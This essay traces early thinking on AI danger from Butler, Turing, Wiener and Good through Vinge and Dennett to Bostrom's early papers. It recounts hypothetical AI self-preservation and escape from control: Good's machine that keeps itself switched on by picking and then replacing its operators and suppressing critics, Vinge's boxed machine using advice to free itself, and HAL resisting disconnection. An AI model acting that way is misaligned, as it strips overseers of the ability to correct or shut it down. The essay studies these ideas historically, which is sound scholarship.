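# How Dennett, Bostrom and other thinkers framed the dangers of advanced AI before 2015

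## Early warnings about thinking machines, from Butler to Vinge

Between 1863 and 2014 some mathematicians, engineers, novelists and philosophers argued that thinking machines could endanger the people who build them, but they disagreed about the source of the danger. Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, feared machines that would outthink people, a danger that grows with the machine's intelligence. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes how such a machine could take control and use it for ends that no human shares. Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind who died in 2024, feared that people would hand their judgement over to systems that understand almost nothing, a worry the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had voiced in the 1970s. On Dennett's view the danger grows with how much users overestimate a machine's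 understanding, so even a fairly stupid machine can be dangerous.

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, point out that he deliberately left open how it would be built. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence, would match people across the whole range of intellectual work, so a program that can only play chess falls far short, even if it beats every grandmaster. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that follows once machines can design better machines. The singularity is the popular name for the moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and people can no longer predict what will happen. Burden and colleagues trace the word to the mathematician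 John von Neumann in the 1950s, though it caught on only after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used it in a 1993 essay. An existential risk is one that would end humanity or permanently destroy its potential, which arguably includes a future in which people live on forever as machines' pets, even if they are well cared for.

### Butler and Turing: machines as successors

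Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of these ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, begins with *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, dated 13 June 1863 and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Butler applied Darwin's *Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery. He wrote that plants had developed from minerals and animals had followed plants, and that a "mechanical kingdom" was now developing, in which usefulness to humans played the role that natural selection plays among animals. Some machines, like some lineages of animals, shrank as they advanced. The watch, for example, descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive them extinct. Butler argued that people were breeding their own successors, because they were daily giving machines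 more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would be to machines what intellect is to humans.

Butler did not expect the machines that succeeded us to be cruel. Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably live better than in his wild state. Machines would need people to feed them, mend them and help them reproduce, so the interests of the two races would be inseparable, at least until machines could breed unaided. Machines would gain power without seizing it. People would tend more of them each year and depend on them more, and at some point the machines would hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". Butler called for an immediate "war to the death" against every machine. He answered that if readers thought this impossible, their objection proved that their servitude had already begun.

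It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant, because his letter also imagines a fertile union between two steam engines. But his argument about dependence holds even if he was joking, and it applies even to machines as simple as a loom. It is closer to Dennett's fear than to Bostrom's.

Alan Turing, the English mathematician who laid much of the groundwork of computer science, shifted the argument from people's dependence on machines to the machines' intelligence. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester, Turing (1951) described how a machine might learn and improve. Once this process had started, he thought, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. He referred his listeners to *Erewhon* (1872), the novel in which Butler had reworked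 his letter. In another talk, *Can digital computers think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they should as a species "feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

Within a single year, Turing discussed both the possibility of machines taking over and the idea of switching them off. He did not explain why a machine that surpassed us would go on to rule us, and much of the later literature is an attempt to do so.

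### Wiener and Samuel: the purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He showed how a machine could do great harm without wanting anything. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins by rejecting the comforting belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in.

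Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing program gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained, command of the board and mobility, and picks the move with the highest total. A learning program periodically reviews its past games, works out which weights would best have separated wins from losses, and plays on with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat the man who had written it. Similar chess programs played only at the level of a fair amateur, and even the checkers program was weak in the endgame because it applied the same strategy to a nearly empty board as to a full one. Still, Wiener concluded that such programs were no longer under the "completely effective control" of their makers.

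Wiener warned that machines could be dangerous because they act faster than people can understand what they are doing. People may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but perhaps not until long after it has finished. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he can't sense the position of his limbs. Similarly, a working off-switch doesn't help an operator who learns too late that he should press it. For example, a factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he discovers that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

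The military case was worse because nobody could train a learning machine on real nuclear wars. Enough of them to learn from would probably leave no one alive. The machine would have to learn from a war game instead, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points while the country was destroyed. Wiener found the same problem in old stories about magic. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener concluded from such stories that when a machine acts too fast for people to interfere, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He had been making this point for a decade. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, he warned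 in a 1949 draft essay for The New York Times that machines would do what people ask and not what they ought to ask, but the paper's editor turned it down.

Wiener used a different argument for machines that approach human intelligence. He compared them to slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and obedient, although complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. In his argument, the dominance that Butler foresaw comes nearer as machines become more capable. This analogy is much weaker than the bottle factory argument, because a slave had wishes of his own before anyone enslaved him.

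Arthur Samuel of IBM, the man the checkers program had beaten, published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie". It has no will, he argued, and nothing comes out of it that was not put in, except when it occasionally malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by the programmer's rules. He held that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

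Samuel's reply answers the slave analogy well but not the bottle factory example, because Wiener had not supposed that the factory wanted anything. Every intention in that example is the owner's or follows from the owner's by rule, yet the owner is still ruined. The trouble arises from what Samuel called "subsidiary intentions", because a person can write down a goal and a rule for pursuing it without foreseeing what the two together will produce. Samuel's own program was an example, since it found weightings he had not chosen and beat him with them.

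Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments for an editor of Wiener's papers, he attributed Wiener's later writing to "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and called the fears largely unjustified (Samuel, 1981). He also noted that in 1952 Wiener himself had been calm about computers because he thought them far too simple to rival the brain. Samuel granted that integrated circuits had since removed much of the reason for that calm, but he kept his conclusion because he thought people who blame the computer are blaming it "for man's failings". Wiener also attributed the error to the human who states the purpose, but the two men disagreed about whether a human can be relied on to catch it in time.

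### Good: the intelligence explosion and the off-switch

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the mechanism that Turing's remark had lacked, which was that machines could design better machines. Von Neumann had come close to this idea in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He argued that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler automata, but that above that level each could build a more complex one, and the process "can become explosive". Good applied the idea to intelligence in a 1959 lecture at IBM, which Muehlhauser excerpts. He said that once a machine was good enough to design a better one, the machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and said that "the important thing will be to give them the aim of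 serving human beings."

The most quoted version of this argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could presumably do the same, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

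The first step of Good's argument is a definition, and the second is hard to deny. The argument depends mainly on the third, and Good did not explain why each improvement would not be harder to find than the last. If it were, progress might level off instead of exploding. Under his proviso, people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, but they could rely on its answer only if it were already on their side.

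Good nonetheless opened his 1965 paper with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He thought it more likely than not that one would be built by the end of the century, and guessed that it would consist largely of artificial neural circuitry. In a 1998 autobiographical note, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

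A 1970 paper shows that Good was already partway to this view. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good wrote that some people had proposed to keep the machine in check by standing ready to cut its power. He described how that safeguard might fail. The machine recommends who should operate it, suggesting high pay and picking older men who do not worry about losing their jobs. Then it replaces the operators with robots. It has opponents of the machines laughed at as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. He wanted an association to study the question, and hoped that by 1980 people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly.

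The machine in this story uses no force at first. It gives sensible advice, which people follow, and by the time there is anything to resist, a robot is at the switch. Good's example therefore combines the fear that people will give control away with the fear that a machine will take it, which later writers would treat separately. A writer named Cade had argued in 1966 that governments would face a related problem. If a state restricted what its machine could know, it would get poor advice, but lifting the restrictions would in effect mean surrendering to the machine's judgement. Cade expected any state with such an adviser to outdo its rivals, which would then have to surrender to a machine of their own or submit to someone else's.

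In his 1970 argument, Good assumed that the machine would be trying to stay switched on, but he did not say where that aim would come from. Bostrom and others offered an answer only decades later.

### Moravec, Vinge and Leslie

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, approved of machines replacing people. He conceded that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" and that even machines only as clever as humans would have enormous advantages in competition with them. He still argued for building such machines. He reasoned that an unstoppable virus, an asteroid, the swelling sun or an invader from the stars will arrive sooner or later, and that a bigger, more diverse and more competent culture has a better chance of dealing with it. He added that larger disasters are rarer, so a culture that grows fast enough "has a finite chance of surviving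 forever".

The last claim is arithmetically sound. Lasting survival depends on the risk falling fast enough. If the risk of destruction stays at one per cent a century, the chance of lasting a thousand centuries is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000, and it keeps falling towards zero after that. If growth instead halves the risk every century, starting from one per cent, all the future risks add up to only about two per cent, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 98 per cent.

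But the survivor in Moravec's calculation is "our culture", and the humans may be gone. He was content with that because he regarded the machines as the children of human minds. Anyone who disagrees will see the machines' arrival as one of the disasters rather than as insurance against them. Good had raised a further doubt in 1970. If machines cannot be conscious, a world of machines without people would go on in complex and interesting ways, but no one would be aware of it. Good valued such a "zombie world" at zero, which he said was better than many human societies, which he scored below zero because of their misery.

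In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge started from Good's intelligence explosion but objected that Good had not pursued its worst consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, so an abundance of new gadgets without it would not count. He named the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome and argued that locking the machine up would not prevent it. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within some years of their own time, he wrote, they would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free.

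At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the masters' time. They would have a few minutes to judge a proposal that the prisoner had spent a decade preparing. They also cannot refuse all advice, because they built the machine to give it. Vinge's prisoner is in the same position as Good's machine choosing its operators, but uses speed instead of office politics. The thought experiment does depend on the reader's sympathies, though. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, and a person in that position wants to get out. By using a human prisoner, he assumes that a machine would want to get out too, which is a separate question.

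The British astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century* (2003), placed Vinge and the more optimistic futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe". Burden and colleagues find his scepticism reasonable, arguing that the ideas of this period had no formal theory or observations to support them. That criticism is fair to Good and Vinge but less so to Wiener, who could cite a working program.

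The philosopher John Leslie, of the University of Guelph in Canada, discussed machines as one of many dangers to humanity in *The End of the World* (1996). Much of the book defends the doomsday argument, according to which people alive now would be surprisingly early among all the humans who will ever live if humanity had a vast future, which is some reason to expect a shorter one. The argument can only adjust an existing estimate of the risk, so Leslie also had to survey the actual dangers, including computers, nuclear war, disease and nanotechnology. Some of the computer dangers he described were mundane, such as an error that starts a war or the collapse of a network on which people had come to depend for survival. He also considered the replacement of people by machines, which Moravec welcomed. Leslie thought this was not obviously a happy ending, because machines might process information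 without any of the conscious experience that gives a life its value. His treatment of AI is short and adds no new mechanism, but it presented AI to philosophers as one possible cause of human extinction among others.

### What AI could do when they wrote

In the 1980s, when Dennett and Moravec were writing about AI, its most prominent commercial product was the expert system, a program that applies hand-written rules to give advice in one narrow field, such as which parts a customer's computer order needs. Chess programs had just reached master level, but machines still performed poorly in the physical world. In 1979 Moravec's robot cart had taken about five hours to cross a room full of chairs, and in 1981 Samuel blamed the slow arrival of the automatic factory on the difficulty of giving machines sight. By around 2000, when the computer scientists Bill Joy and Douglas Hofstadter took the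 question to a wider public, IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion Garry Kasparov (in 1997) by searching some 200 million positions a second, and people could buy software that took dictation. But no program could reliably tell a cat from a dog in an ordinary photograph. After 2012, faster hardware let researchers train much larger neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. By the time *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, such networks could recognise objects in photographs well, and one system had learned to play several Atari video games from the screen image and the score alone. The best Go programs still lost to top professionals unless given a head start, and no machine could sustain an open-ended conversation or write a competent essay on a subject a user chose.

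## Dennett: the danger of trusting machines that do not understand

Dennett's early warnings about computers were not about superintelligence, though he granted that it was possible in principle. He more or less had to, because he thought human minds were already a kind of machine. In *Consciousness in Human and Robot Minds*, Dennett (1994) wrote that the best reason to believe robots might one day be conscious is that humans are conscious and "we are a sort of robot ourselves". He had also heard the takeover scenario from people who took it seriously. In March 1995 he chaired a workshop at Tufts University, where he taught, and the participants included Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Bryson and Kime report in *Just Another Artifact* that the group discussed a future in which machines made all the critical decisions and inevitably decided that humanity was not worth supporting.

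Dennett defended AI research in *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence* (1988) against philosophers who dismissed it without examining it. He described the mind as a "gadget", a collection of shortcuts and quick fixes that natural selection had put together. He liked that AI researchers settled arguments about what a machine could do by building it and watching it fail. He supported the research but worried about software that people were already buying, and about what its users would believe it could do.

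### Weizenbaum and ELIZA

Weizenbaum had encountered this problem at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about twenty years before Dennett wrote about it. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. ELIZA searched each sentence for a keyword from a ranked list, split the sentence around it and put some of the pieces into a ready-made reply. One rule turned a sentence beginning "I am" into a question beginning "How long have you been", and it worked as well on "I am blah" as on "I am unhappy". If ELIZA found no keyword, it produced a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

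Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can seem to know nothing without arousing suspicion. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. The user supplied all the understanding in the conversation. The Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin recounts that many users eagerly confided intimate details and credited the program with empathy, and that some practising psychotherapists thought it could automate their work. According to the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, other people believed that he had solved the problem of getting computers to understand ordinary language.

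Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Telling her that ELIZA was a program could not have protected her, because she already knew. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes Weizenbaum's 1976 remark that he had not realised a short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". These stories from around one laboratory show that a machine needs very little ability to be taken for something that understands, though not how many users saw through the program.

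In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum warned that people would raise computers to a mythical status and then willingly submit to them. He also separated calculation from judgement, and argued that a computer should not do the work of a judge or a therapist even if it could, because that work requires the understanding of someone who has lived a human life. Dennett also feared that people would overestimate computers, but he never accepted this limit. He thought a machine that really is better at a job should generally do it, so most disputes about what to delegate depend on what the machine can do.

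### The Turing test and the trouble with demonstrations

Dennett set out his version of the worry in *Can Machines Think?* (1985, reprinted in 2004). He complained that philosophers had argued for years about whether a machine could think while overlooking why the answer mattered. It mattered, he argued, because institutions were about to put computers into sensitive roles and depend on their cognitive powers, and overestimating those powers could do enormous harm. People needed a way to find out what a computer could do, and Dennett thought Turing had given them one in 1950.

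In Turing's test a questioner exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the questioner cannot tell which is which. Dennett held that Turing meant this as "nothing more than a philosophical conversation-stopper", a test so hard that even a stern sceptic would have to accept the result. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a message to an AI mailing list, quotes that passage and reports Dennett's two conclusions, that the test is strong enough in the unrestricted form Turing gave it and that weakened versions of it are everywhere.

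Dennett invented a test for great cities to show how a short test could reveal so much. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat quenelles de brochet à la Nantua (pike dumplings in a crayfish sauce) for lunch. A city with everything on this list almost certainly has thousands of other things that the visitor didn't check, even though pike dumplings themselves don't make a city great. A small town could cheat by hiring some musicians, a few athletes and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt, but nobody would bother unless passing the test had become valuable in itself.

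Conversation works as a test of understanding because understanding an ordinary sentence can require almost any piece of knowledge. Dennett borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The committee denied the group a parade permit because they advocated violence." Here "they" means the group. If "feared" replaces "advocated", "they" means the committee. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader can only tell who "they" are by knowing something about committees, parades and what each side is likely to want.

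The philosopher Ned Block had objected that a machine might pass the Turing test without any intelligence, by storing a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looking up the right one. Dennett answered that no one could build such a machine, because the number of possible conversations grows far too fast. A vocabulary of 850 words gives $850^{20}$, or about $4 \times 10^{58}$, strings of twenty words. If only one in a trillion trillion of them is a sensible question, that still leaves about $4 \times 10^{34}$ possible openings. The questioner could then ask two questions in a row in about $10^{69}$ ways, far more than the roughly $10^{50}$ atoms in the earth. A machine that passes must therefore work its answers out, and Dennett thought it unlikely that any computer ever would pass. However, the calculation rules out only the stored list and leaves open how a machine that did pass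 would have to work.

A restricted test loses this strength because a program's designers can prepare for the questions. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's program PARRY imitated a paranoid patient, and psychiatrists who interviewed it by teletype could not reliably distinguish it from real patients. But they asked it only what psychiatrists ask patients, and a paranoid patient can plausibly evade almost any question. Weizenbaum ridiculed the method in a 1974 letter to a computing journal, claiming that he had modelled infantile autism by the same standard with a typewriter that did not respond at all.

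Dennett's most instructive example was CYRUS, a much better program that Janet Kolodner, a doctoral student at Yale, wrote to study how human memory is organised. It modelled the memory of Cyrus Vance, the US Secretary of State under President Carter. The program took in news-agency reports about Vance's activities, filed each event under several headings, and answered typed questions as if it were Vance. It could also reconstruct events that nobody had reported to it. When a user asked whether Vance's wife had ever met the wife of Menachem Begin, the Israeli prime minister, CYRUS replied that she had, at a state dinner in Israel in January 1980. It had inferred this from the two men's attendance at such a dinner, since wives usually go to them.

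Anyone who saw that answer would be inclined to think CYRUS knew a good deal about diplomats and their marriages. Dennett asked it whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, to see if it knew that Indira Gandhi and Margaret Thatcher were women. CYRUS could not answer yes or no, although it handled very similar questions easily. Then, in April 1980, while Dennett was visiting the Yale laboratory, the real Vance resigned. CYRUS could not process the news, and Dennett remarked that it might have had less trouble with a report of a witch turning Vance into a frog. The program had categories for fewer than two dozen kinds of event, such as flights, meetings and state dinners, and none for resignations.

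Kolodner had built a serious model of memory in CYRUS, and its answer about the dinner was a real inference. The viewer's mistake is to apply to a program a rule that works well for people. A person who can work out who attended a state dinner also knows what a woman is and that officials sometimes quit, so a few good answers from a person are a reliable sign of thousands more. CYRUS's good answers stopped abruptly, and nothing in them showed where they would stop. If such a program gave advice on drug doses, a doctor who had seen twenty good answers would have the same reason to trust the next one, and no way to tell if it lay outside the program's range.

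Dennett later chaired the committee for the Loebner Prize, a contest first held in Boston in 1991, in which each program had to converse on only one topic. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) argued that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. Dennett was kinder, writing in his foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008) that the contests had enriched people's sense of what machines can do. But Dennett's own account of CYRUS suggests that Shieber was right about the restricted test, which rewards programmers for the kind of narrow performance that misleads an audience.

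### HAL and who is to blame

If people hand decisions to computers, some of those decisions will do harm, and someone must answer for it. Dennett discussed this in *When HAL Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), which MIT Press republished online as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020). HAL is the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills four of the five astronauts on its ship.

A murder conviction requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind. Dennett pointed out that a purpose and some beliefs are enough for this, without any feeling of guilt, and he thought that the chess computer Deep Blue already had a minimal version of both. He called it an "intentional system", meaning that people can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts sensibly on them. Dennett credited Deep Blue with winning the first game of its 1996 match against Kasparov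 because its programmers had not found the winning moves themselves.

Dennett did not think this made Deep Blue morally responsible for anything. Responsibility also requires what he called higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about one's own beliefs and desires about one's own desires. An agent with this capacity can notice how it makes decisions, criticise its habits and change them. Deep Blue avoided searching the same branch twice only because its designers had built in that policy, which it could not reconsider. HAL has higher-order intentionality, so he can reconsider his policies, and he can also lie. When he remarks that he has never seen anything quite like a certain fault before, he not only reacts to something new but notices that it is new.

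HAL is therefore a proper candidate for blame, and Dennett considered the usual excuses, including insanity, brainwashing and duress. The astronauts had planned to disconnect HAL, who did not know that he could recover from it. If HAL also believed that the mission mattered more than anything else and would fail without him, he faced the same dilemma as a human in his place. Unlike the machine in Good's 1970 story, HAL has a clear reason to resist being switched off, because he has a job to finish. Dennett presented this as a case for HAL's defence, not as a forecast of what real machines would do.

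Dennett argued that existing machines such as Deep Blue can act but can't be held responsible for what they do. If a hospital gives such a system the final word on treatment, the blame must still fall on a person, perhaps one who no longer has much say. Dennett also dismissed the film's claim that HAL's series is "foolproof". Any program that handles a huge number of possibilities has to cut its search short and will sometimes miss what it needed, so even an extremely reliable machine needs someone who can catch its mistakes.

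### The argument of 2015

Dennett combined these concerns in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, a short essay that the online magazine Edge published in January 2015. He thought alarm about the singularity distracted people from a nearer disaster, which would need no further breakthroughs. He believed people were about to give up control of their affairs to "artificial agents that can't think".

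Dennett's argument begins with individually sensible choices. Nobody should do long calculations on paper when a calculator is faster and almost never wrong, or memorise train timetables that a phone can display. A GPS system cannot think in any meaningful sense, but it keeps track of its owner's location better than he does. Dennett called each step "an offer you can't refuse". Nobody decides to give up control as a whole, so there is never a point when a sensible person would object.

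Dennett argued that as machines improve, using them stops being optional. His example was a doctor with a diagnostic system such as IBM's Watson, the question-answering computer that had beaten human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. If Watson turned out to diagnose better than human experts, he wrote, doctors would be morally obliged to use its results, and one who defied it would be "asking for a malpractice suit". If the system is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the doctor in 85, and their errors are unrelated, the system will be right and the doctor wrong in about 14 cases, and the reverse will happen in about four. A doctor who can't tell which kind of case she is facing should always defer. She will then misdiagnose five patients instead of fifteen, although she would have diagnosed about four of those five correctly on her own.

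Dennett next claimed that people would give machines more authority than they deserve, because they would credit them with understanding. He recalled that early AI researchers had distinguished artificial intelligence, which gets a job done by any means that work, from cognitive simulation, which tries to reproduce human thinking, including its mistakes. The public had forgotten the distinction. When a machine did something impressive, people imagined a humanlike agent inside, although the recent successes had mostly come from searching huge amounts of data for useful patterns, without any attempt to make the machine understand them. Dennett cited ELIZA (which he misdated to the early 1970s) as evidence that people have always done this. He thought people would be tempted to ask more of these systems than their designers intended, and to trust the results.

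People who defer to machines would also lose their own skills. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), Dennett compared this to the way primates, whose diet supplied plenty of vitamin C, lost the ability to make their own and came to depend on that diet. Suppose that years of deferring to the system reduce the doctor's unaided accuracy from 85 cases in 100 to 60. No patient will notice while the system is running, because she follows its diagnoses. When it fails, she will misdiagnose 40 patients out of 100 instead of 15. In 2015 Dennett thought people were already this dependent on the internet, and claimed that panic after a crash could destroy society in a few days, though he gave no evidence for that figure.

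He concluded that the real danger was machines "basically clueless in almost all regards" receiving authority far beyond their competence. The doctor's case alone is not enough to establish this, because the machine's authority there is warranted. The conclusion also depends on the claim that users will extend that authority to questions the machine can't handle, as a viewer of CYRUS would be inclined to do. Loss of skill is a separate danger, which would arise even if every user knew exactly what the machine could do and never trusted it too far. Dennett recognised this when he wrote that delegating the drudgery of thought was harmless as long as people did not delude themselves about the machines and kept their own abilities in use.

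He repeated the argument with a small change in his book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), where the danger is that people "will over-estimate the comprehension of our latest thinking tools" (quoted in Maden, *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?*, 2024). The earlier version depended on machines being clueless, but this one could remain true however much machines improve, because it requires only that people overestimate what machines understand.

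### Competence without comprehension

Dennett said these systems have "competence without comprehension", the ability to do a task well without understanding it. He drew the idea from Darwin and Turing. One of Darwin's critics complained in 1868 that, according to the theory of natural selection, something could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett agreed that the theory implied this and thought it was true. Natural selection produced the eye without any understanding of optics, and termites build ventilated mounds although no termite has a plan of one. Turing showed the same for calculation. When he wrote his 1936 paper, a "computer" was usually a human clerk, and he broke the clerk's work into steps so simple that a machine could carry them out without knowing what a number is.

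This matters to Dennett's warning because if a blind process can produce an eye, excellent work does not prove that whatever produced it understands the work. Users' mistaken belief that a competent machine understands what it is doing is also hard to correct by experience, since the machine keeps giving them good results that reinforce the belief.

Dennett thought that comprehension came in degrees and consisted of many competences working together, not that it was a special ingredient that brains have and computers can never have. So a machine that lacks comprehension must also lack abilities that someone could test. CYRUS failed to understand resignations in the sense that it could do nothing with the news of one. On this view, to say that a machine does not understand is to predict that it will fail at some related task, which anyone can check by asking it another question.

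### Does understanding matter if the results are reliable?

People are right to trust many things that understand nothing, which is an obvious objection to Dennett's warning. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years, relying on its record, before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. By the same reasoning, a patient should choose a system that is right 95 times in 100 over a sympathetic human who is right 85 times. Dennett accepted all of this, and wrote that whether Watson could think was "beside the point" when choosing a diagnosis.

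His best reply is that a record covers only the kinds of case that are in it. CYRUS had an excellent record on state dinners, but that didn't show how it would handle a resignation. Understanding helps most when something unexpected happens, because an agent that understands its work can notice that a case is strange and ask for help. Dennett had singled out this ability in HAL. A machine without it may answer the strange case in the same confident tone as all the others, and a user whose own skill has decayed will not notice the problem either.

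One could object that a machine can give a warning without understanding anything. An engineer can program it to flag any case that differs too much from those it has handled before. Dennett also proposed practical remedies. He thought advertisements for software should state all its known shortcomings, as drug companies must list side effects, and that people should ridicule the "cute, ever-more-human voices" that encourage users to imagine a mind. He wanted prison for makers who hide those shortcomings behind an imitation of a human being. In a 2023 essay, which Crooked Timber (2023) quotes, he compared such "counterfeit people" to counterfeit money.

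If these measures worked, the machine's lack of understanding would do little harm, leaving only the loss of skill. But a maker can list only the gaps it knows about, and Kolodner had presumably not thought of a resignation until Vance resigned. Weizenbaum's secretary, moreover, already knew what a label would have told her. The objection works for calculators and other tools whose limits are obvious, but is much weaker for a machine that talks, because fluent conversation suggests a breadth the machine may not have.

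Reliability doesn't remove the danger of lost skill, and may make it worse. People stay in practice when a system fails every week, but if it fails once in twenty years, hardly anyone left on the staff will remember how to manage without it.

### What if machines come to understand?

Dennett's description of machines as clueless in almost all regards was fair in January 2015, but it does not fit today's language models, which can discuss nearly any subject and would have no trouble with the question that CYRUS could not answer. If comprehension consists of competences, as Dennett thought, then a machine that keeps acquiring them is gradually coming to understand, and his premise that machines do not understand is gradually becoming false.

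Dennett could reply that his warning concerns a gap between what people believe and what is true, which better machines may not close. If a system improves but its users' trust grows even faster, they are in more danger than before. His argument about skills becomes stronger as machines improve, because a hospital with a better diagnostic system has less reason to train people who could replace it. Maden makes a similar point with a tractor, which takes over the labour of ploughing but leaves the farmer's understanding intact. If a machine takes over the understanding too, no one can step in when it breaks.

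This reply does not explain why people should withhold authority from a machine that really does understand its job. Dennett gave a reason in his 2019 essay, where he argued that people should build tools and not colleagues because an artificial agent would be too invulnerable to make a believable promise. Human promises are believable partly because a person who breaks one can suffer for it. An agent whose owners can copy it and restore it from a backup has much less to lose. In 1997 Dennett had already used the possibility of restoring a machine to argue that the astronaut who disconnected HAL committed assault and not murder, since he had only removed HAL's memory units and not smashed them.

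This is a good reason not to give such machines authority, but people may do it anyway. Dennett had argued that each step towards dependence is an offer people can't refuse, and a machine that understands its work would be the hardest to refuse. If such a machine had aims of its own, those aims could endanger its users even if they judged its abilities perfectly.

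## Bostrom's papers, 1998 to 2012: why a smarter machine need not share human goals

Good's machine of 1970 wanted to stay switched on and Vinge's prisoner wanted to get out, but neither writer explained why a machine would have such goals. Bostrom worked on that question between 1998 and 2012. He eventually concluded that a machine can be extremely intelligent without caring about anything people care about, and that almost any goal it has will give it reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Much of this answer came from other people, some of whom posted to the same internet mailing list as he did.

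### From a definition to a class of danger

The list belonged to the Extropians, a movement that began in California in the late 1980s and hoped that technology would free people from ageing and the limits of their brains. In *FAQ*, a message to the list that August, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence in almost the same words as in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). The longer paper is mainly a forecast based on computer hardware, but it also explains what counts as superintelligence. The machine must outdo people in fields including "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". Companies and the scientific community do not qualify because they are not single intellects and nobody can, for example, hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

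The definition concerns only performance, so it leaves open whether the machine is conscious. Dennett's main complaint, that users overestimate what machines understand, would hardly apply to such a machine. Even by his standard, a machine that surpassed everyone in wisdom and social skill would presumably understand what it was doing.

Bostrom wrote little about the danger of superintelligent machines in 1998. He called it "a contentious topic" whether programmers could guarantee that these machines would obey people, or at least not harm them. He expected people to build the machines even without a guarantee, partly for profit and partly because some people would not mind if machines gradually displaced humans.

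In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. He classed the danger from advanced AI as an "existential risk", his term for a risk that affects everyone and allows no recovery. People usually learn to manage a hazard by suffering it a few times, but they cannot learn this way from an existential disaster. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of such a disaster below 25 per cent, though he called this a subjective opinion.

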